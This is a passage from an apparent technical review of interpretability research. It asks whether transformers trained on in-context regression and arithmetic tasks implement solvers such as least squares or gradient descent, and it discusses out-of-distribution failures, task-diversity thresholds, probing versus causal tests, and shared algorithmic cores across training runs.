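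*Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (Quemy, September 2026) also connects language models with optimal transport, but it studies how token vectors move between layers, not how words are matched with other words. A token has one vector after layer 5, for example, and another after layer 6. Across many tokens, these vectors form two clouds of points, and the network pairs each point in the first cloud with a point in the second. Quemy asks whether a different pairing would have taken less total movement to turn the first cloud into the second.

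Suppose a network moves two tokens on a line, one from 0 to 2 and the other from 1 to 5. The total squared distance is 4 + 16 = 20. Swapping the destinations would give 25 + 1 = 26, so the network's pairing is optimal. Quemy made this comparison for samples of 4,000 tokens in two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, after projecting the vectors to 16 dimensions and subtracting the movement that all tokens share.

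In the last layer, the tokens' movements agreed closely with the optimal ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.88. In the first layer, the correlations were only 0.41 and 0.50. The cost was close to the minimum wherever Quemy could measure it, except in the last layer of the smaller model, where it was 14% to 27% above the minimum. The sample was too small to judge the cost of most middle layers individually.

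A network can show such agreement without solving a transport problem. Shifting all the points equally is always optimal, and so is stretching the cloud evenly in all directions. Even the untrained Pythia-160m had a correlation of 0.64 in its last layer, where its movements were almost entirely linear. Training raised this to 0.86 and made the movements mostly nonlinear, so part of the agreement is learned. But training also lowered the correlation in the first layer, from 0.52 to 0.37, so it does not bring every layer closer to optimal transport. Quemy's result describes how the layers move their tokens and is not evidence for the dual solver in Daneshmand's construction. The result could still help to summarise or replace a layer, because an optimal movement of this kind is always the gradient of a single convex function.

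## Where the match with a solver breaks down

A textbook least-squares solver works on any regression problem, whatever the size or direction of its inputs, but a network may work only on problems like those in its training data. Unfamiliar problems are therefore a stricter test of whether the network contains a solver. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, ran such tests on a standard 12-layer transformer and concluded that neither least squares nor gradient descent explains its behaviour.

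### Inputs from outside the training range

Hill and colleagues used 20-dimensional inputs, up to 40 examples and no noise, as Garg and colleagues had, but took all the training inputs from a random ten-dimensional subspace. They then tested the network on inputs from the perpendicular subspace and from the whole space. Least squares solves these problems exactly once it has enough examples, but the network predicted well only in the training subspace and made large errors elsewhere. When the researchers gradually replaced the part of each input that lay in the training subspace with a part outside it, the error also rose gradually.

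Hill and colleagues tested whether the network was running least squares on the familiar part of each input and ignoring the rest. The network's errors did not match those of least squares run on the familiar part alone.

Two further shifts gave similar results. In one, the inputs covered all 20 dimensions, but the hidden vectors w used in training came from a ten-dimensional subspace. The network failed on hidden vectors from the perpendicular subspace. In the other, the researchers multiplied all the inputs by a factor between 0.5 and 10. The error of least squares stayed flat, while the network's error grew rapidly as the scale moved away from the one used in training. Training on scales 1, 2 and 3 together reduced this problem substantially.

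Even on familiar problems, least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate once there were enough examples to determine w.

Hill and colleagues propose looking at the geometry of the activations just before the final readout, rather than matching the network to a known algorithm. For familiar prompts, these activations lie mostly along two directions that are nearly the same every time, while the main directions vary for unfamiliar prompts. A test based on this "spectral signature" accepted 94% of prompts from the training subspace and 19% of those from the perpendicular one. The signature could help to detect prompts that a network will get wrong, but it does not offer another explanation of how the network computes its answers. Because the readout uses a single direction, training would tend to concentrate the last activations near it whatever the earlier layers do.

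### What a tuned solver would also get wrong

These failures rule out exact least squares but are weaker evidence against an iterative solver, because training tunes the solver's step sizes and preconditioner to the training problems. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that gradient descent with a tuned step size fails outside the training range in the same way as their trained layer.

The effect of scale is easy to calculate. Suppose a network takes 12 gradient steps with η = 1, and S has eigenvalue 1 in some direction. A single step then removes the whole error in that direction. Multiplying the inputs by s changes the eigenvalue to s², so each step multiplies the error by 1 − s²:

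| Input scale s | Factor per step | Error left after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | −1.25 | 15 times the original |
| 2 | −3 | 530,000 times the original |

Training on several scales would favour a smaller step that is safe for all of them, which fits the improvement Hill and colleagues saw.

The reply also covers the restricted hidden vectors. If w always lies in a ten-dimensional subspace, the best preconditioner discards everything outside it. The solver then needs ten examples instead of 20, but it can never produce a w from the perpendicular subspace. Hill and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained with subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions. The error levelled off once the number of examples roughly matched the dimension of the subspace, and a network's implied w lay almost entirely within the training subspace.

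A similar argument applies to restricted inputs. Training hardly constrains how the weights act on input directions absent from the training prompts, so a stored preconditioner could have any effect on them. This predicts failure, but not which wrong answers the network will give. A better test would compare the network's answers with those of a particular tuned solver, as von Oswald and colleagues did for linear attention. Hill and colleagues' baselines include gradient descent, but not with a preconditioner learned from the training prompts.

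Unsuitable step sizes do not explain every failure. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on systems of 20 equations in five unknowns, then tested it with hidden vectors ten times larger, without changing the inputs. The eigenvalues of S stay the same, so every step size remains as suitable as before. Starting from zero, gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method all produce estimates ten times larger, and their squared errors grow by a factor of 100. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about 100 million.

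The limited number of layers explains part of the accuracy gap on familiar problems, since a solver limited to 12 steps would also stop before converging. But Liu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly improved between 32 and 64 layers. The best squared error was around 10⁻⁸, almost a million times the error of gradient descent run to convergence. They attribute this partly to multiplication, which all these solvers require. A single softmax head cannot square a number exactly for all inputs, and an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply still had a squared error of about 10⁻⁶.

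Linear attention can multiply exactly, and it matches gradient descent more reliably than standard transformers do. When von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the hidden vectors, their trained linear-attention layer still had the same loss as a gradient step. The claims about linear attention are therefore much better supported than those about standard transformers, which at best approximate a solver over a limited range.

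### How many different problems the training data contain

A network can also rely on the limited number of hidden vectors it saw in training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a list of M vectors before training and built every training prompt from one of them, with new inputs and new noise. They compared the trained network with two predictors.

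The memorising predictor is a Bayesian who knows the list and believes that no other hidden vectors exist. It averages the listed vectors,

ŵ = Σₘ pₘwₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp( −Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)² / 2σ² ),

where σ² is the noise variance. Vectors that fit the examples better get more weight. The other predictor is ridge regression,

ŵ = (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

which is the best choice if w can be any vector drawn from a standard normal distribution.

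Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new problem has slope 1.8. After one example with input 1 and label 1.8, the memorising predictor estimates 1.34 and ridge regression estimates 1.44. After ten such examples, ridge regression estimates 1.76, but the memorising predictor estimates 1.00 because the added data lead it to assign nearly all the probability to slope 1, the listed slope closer to 1.8.

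In eight dimensions, with up to 16 examples per prompt, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorising predictor when the list length M was at most about 64. With longer lists, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper threshold when they increased the amount of training data without lengthening the list. For lists of about 1,000 to 16,384 (2¹⁴) vectors, more training took the network further from ridge regression. For lists of 32,768 (2¹⁵) vectors or more, it brought the network closer, including on hidden vectors that were not on the list.

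Above the threshold, training leads to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss for any finite list. The experiment does not show how the network computes the ridge-regression estimate.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about 2¹⁴ vectors in eight dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32. This growth is slow compared with the number of vectors needed to cover all directions, which grows exponentially with the dimension. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

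Most of the regression studies draw a new hidden vector for every prompt, so they are far above any such threshold. Their results may not hold for narrower training data. Similarly, TD learning did not emerge when all the training problems shared their features or dynamics.

Training data can also leave out part of the space without causing a failure. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies networks trained on hidden vectors that all lie within some angle of one direction. When this angle is large enough, the network does about equally well on vectors in every direction, including those it never trained on. Even a narrow range of angles includes vectors with some component in each dimension, whereas the subspaces of Hill and colleagues leave out ten dimensions completely. This may be why their networks failed so badly.

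### Explanations of the threshold

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) derives a threshold for a single linear attention layer when the dimension d is very large. If the layer is trained on M distinct hidden vectors, with long prompts and plenty of training data, the gap between its error on new hidden vectors and its error on the training ones is proportional to 1 − M/d when M is below d, and zero when M is above d.

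In eight dimensions, that formula would put the threshold at eight vectors instead of more than 16,000. The thresholds probably differ because one linear layer can store only a matrix, not a list of individual vectors. The matrix can capture which directions the training vectors span, and d vectors are normally enough to span all d dimensions. A deep softmax network can also memorise individual vectors, so it needs many more of them before training stops favouring memorisation.

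Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small network raised the threshold but widening a bigger one made no difference, so a network's capacity does not seem to fully explain the threshold. Nguyen (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attributes it to learning speed instead. In a small transformer, the parts that memorise and the parts that generalise learn largely independently, and their relative speeds determine which method the network ends up using.

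*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising fits the training data better but becomes more complex as the list of training tasks grows. A formula based on this trade-off, with three fitted constants, predicts the outputs of transformers throughout training on three kinds of task, including linear regression. It also accounts for networks that generalise at first and memorise later. This shift happens because, with enough data, even a small advantage in accuracy outweighs the extra complexity.

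Speed and capacity may both matter. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on sequences from K different Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They found evidence of two thresholds:

- Below the lower one, the network memorises the chains before it has learned to generalise. This threshold depends on which circuit forms faster.
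- Between the two, the network generalises first and memorises later. The delay grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)² as K approaches the upper threshold K₂.
- Above the upper one, the network appears to generalise indefinitely, probably because it can no longer store the chains reliably.

Nobody has yet shown that regression has the same two thresholds. If it does, a researcher could correctly identify a general solver in a network, and further training could then replace that solver with a memorised list.

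### Quantities that a network holds but does not use

A network can also solve its task almost perfectly and still mislead a researcher about its method. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find a single digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the position of the digit, counting from zero on the right, the answer is

⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

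where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod means taking the remainder. For N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, the steps give 34.5, then 34, then 4.

The networks were right on 99.83% of combinations of N and B that were not in the training data. Linear probes also recovered every step of the formula. At the position in the prompt that holds D, they decoded B^D almost perfectly (R² = 1.00) and the quotient nearly as well, both before and after rounding (R² = 0.96). The answer was easiest to decode late in the network, where the output is produced. One would expect this order if the network followed the formula.

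In the controls, several of these quantities were substantially decodable from untrained networks, which was already a reason for caution. Untrained models had similarly scored well when researchers compared GPT models with finetuned copies.

Darade and Thorat then tested whether the output positions use the quotient stored at D's position. In every layer, they gave the output positions the keys and values for D's position from another problem. For example, suppose the network is solving N = 345 and receives the keys and values from N = 375, with the same B and D. If it reads the quotient from D's position, its answer should change from 4 to 7.

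| What differed in the other problem | Kept the original answer | Gave the other problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | – |
| B | 100% | – |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore take only D from this position, although the quotient is also available there. In another test, the researchers kept about 20% of the attention connections, and the model still reached 93% accuracy. In this reduced network, N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes and combine there.

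The result rules out one natural version of the staged calculation, in which D's position computes the quotient and passes it on. The output positions might still collect N, B and D separately and then apply the formula. Although the result concerns arithmetic rather than an iterative solver, the same doubt applies to the quantities that Akyürek and colleagues decoded from regression networks.

### Structure shared by separate training runs

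Darade and Thorat found nearly the same routes in all three of their networks, which shared 17 of 18 connections between positions. The routes are therefore less likely to be an accident of one run. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks systematically for such shared structure.

An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a layer's activations that are necessary and sufficient for the network to perform its task. To find one, Schiffman looks for directions in which the activations vary strongly and to which the output is sensitive. Schiffman then tests whether keeping only these directions preserves the network's accuracy and whether removing them reduces it to about chance.

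Three one-layer transformers trained on the same four-state Markov chain had almost unrelated weights. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations, and these cores were nearly perpendicular to one another. But after a change of coordinates, the contents of the cores had correlations of about 0.99.

Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core's next state from its current one, and its eigenvalues matched those of the Markov chain. But almost any three numbers that distinguish the four states would give the same eigenvalues, because the fit recovers how the states follow one another in the data. The shared core therefore shows only that all three networks keep track of the current state, which any accurate predictor must do.

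In a more demanding case, addition modulo 53, the networks shared a type of mechanism but differed in its details. When they began to solve new problems, adding 1 to an input corresponded to a rotation within the core, but the frequencies of the rotations differed between runs. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as the networks added redundant copies of the same computation.

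In six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Schiffman found a single direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Reversing it switched the verb form the models chose. This is good evidence of a shared representation, though choosing between "is" and "are" does not require an iterative method.

Networks can also share a core but use different algorithms. For example, the Clock and Pizza methods for modular addition both place numbers on circles, so both would produce rotations. Even when a few training runs agree, the next may not, since the small sorting transformers learned two different methods.
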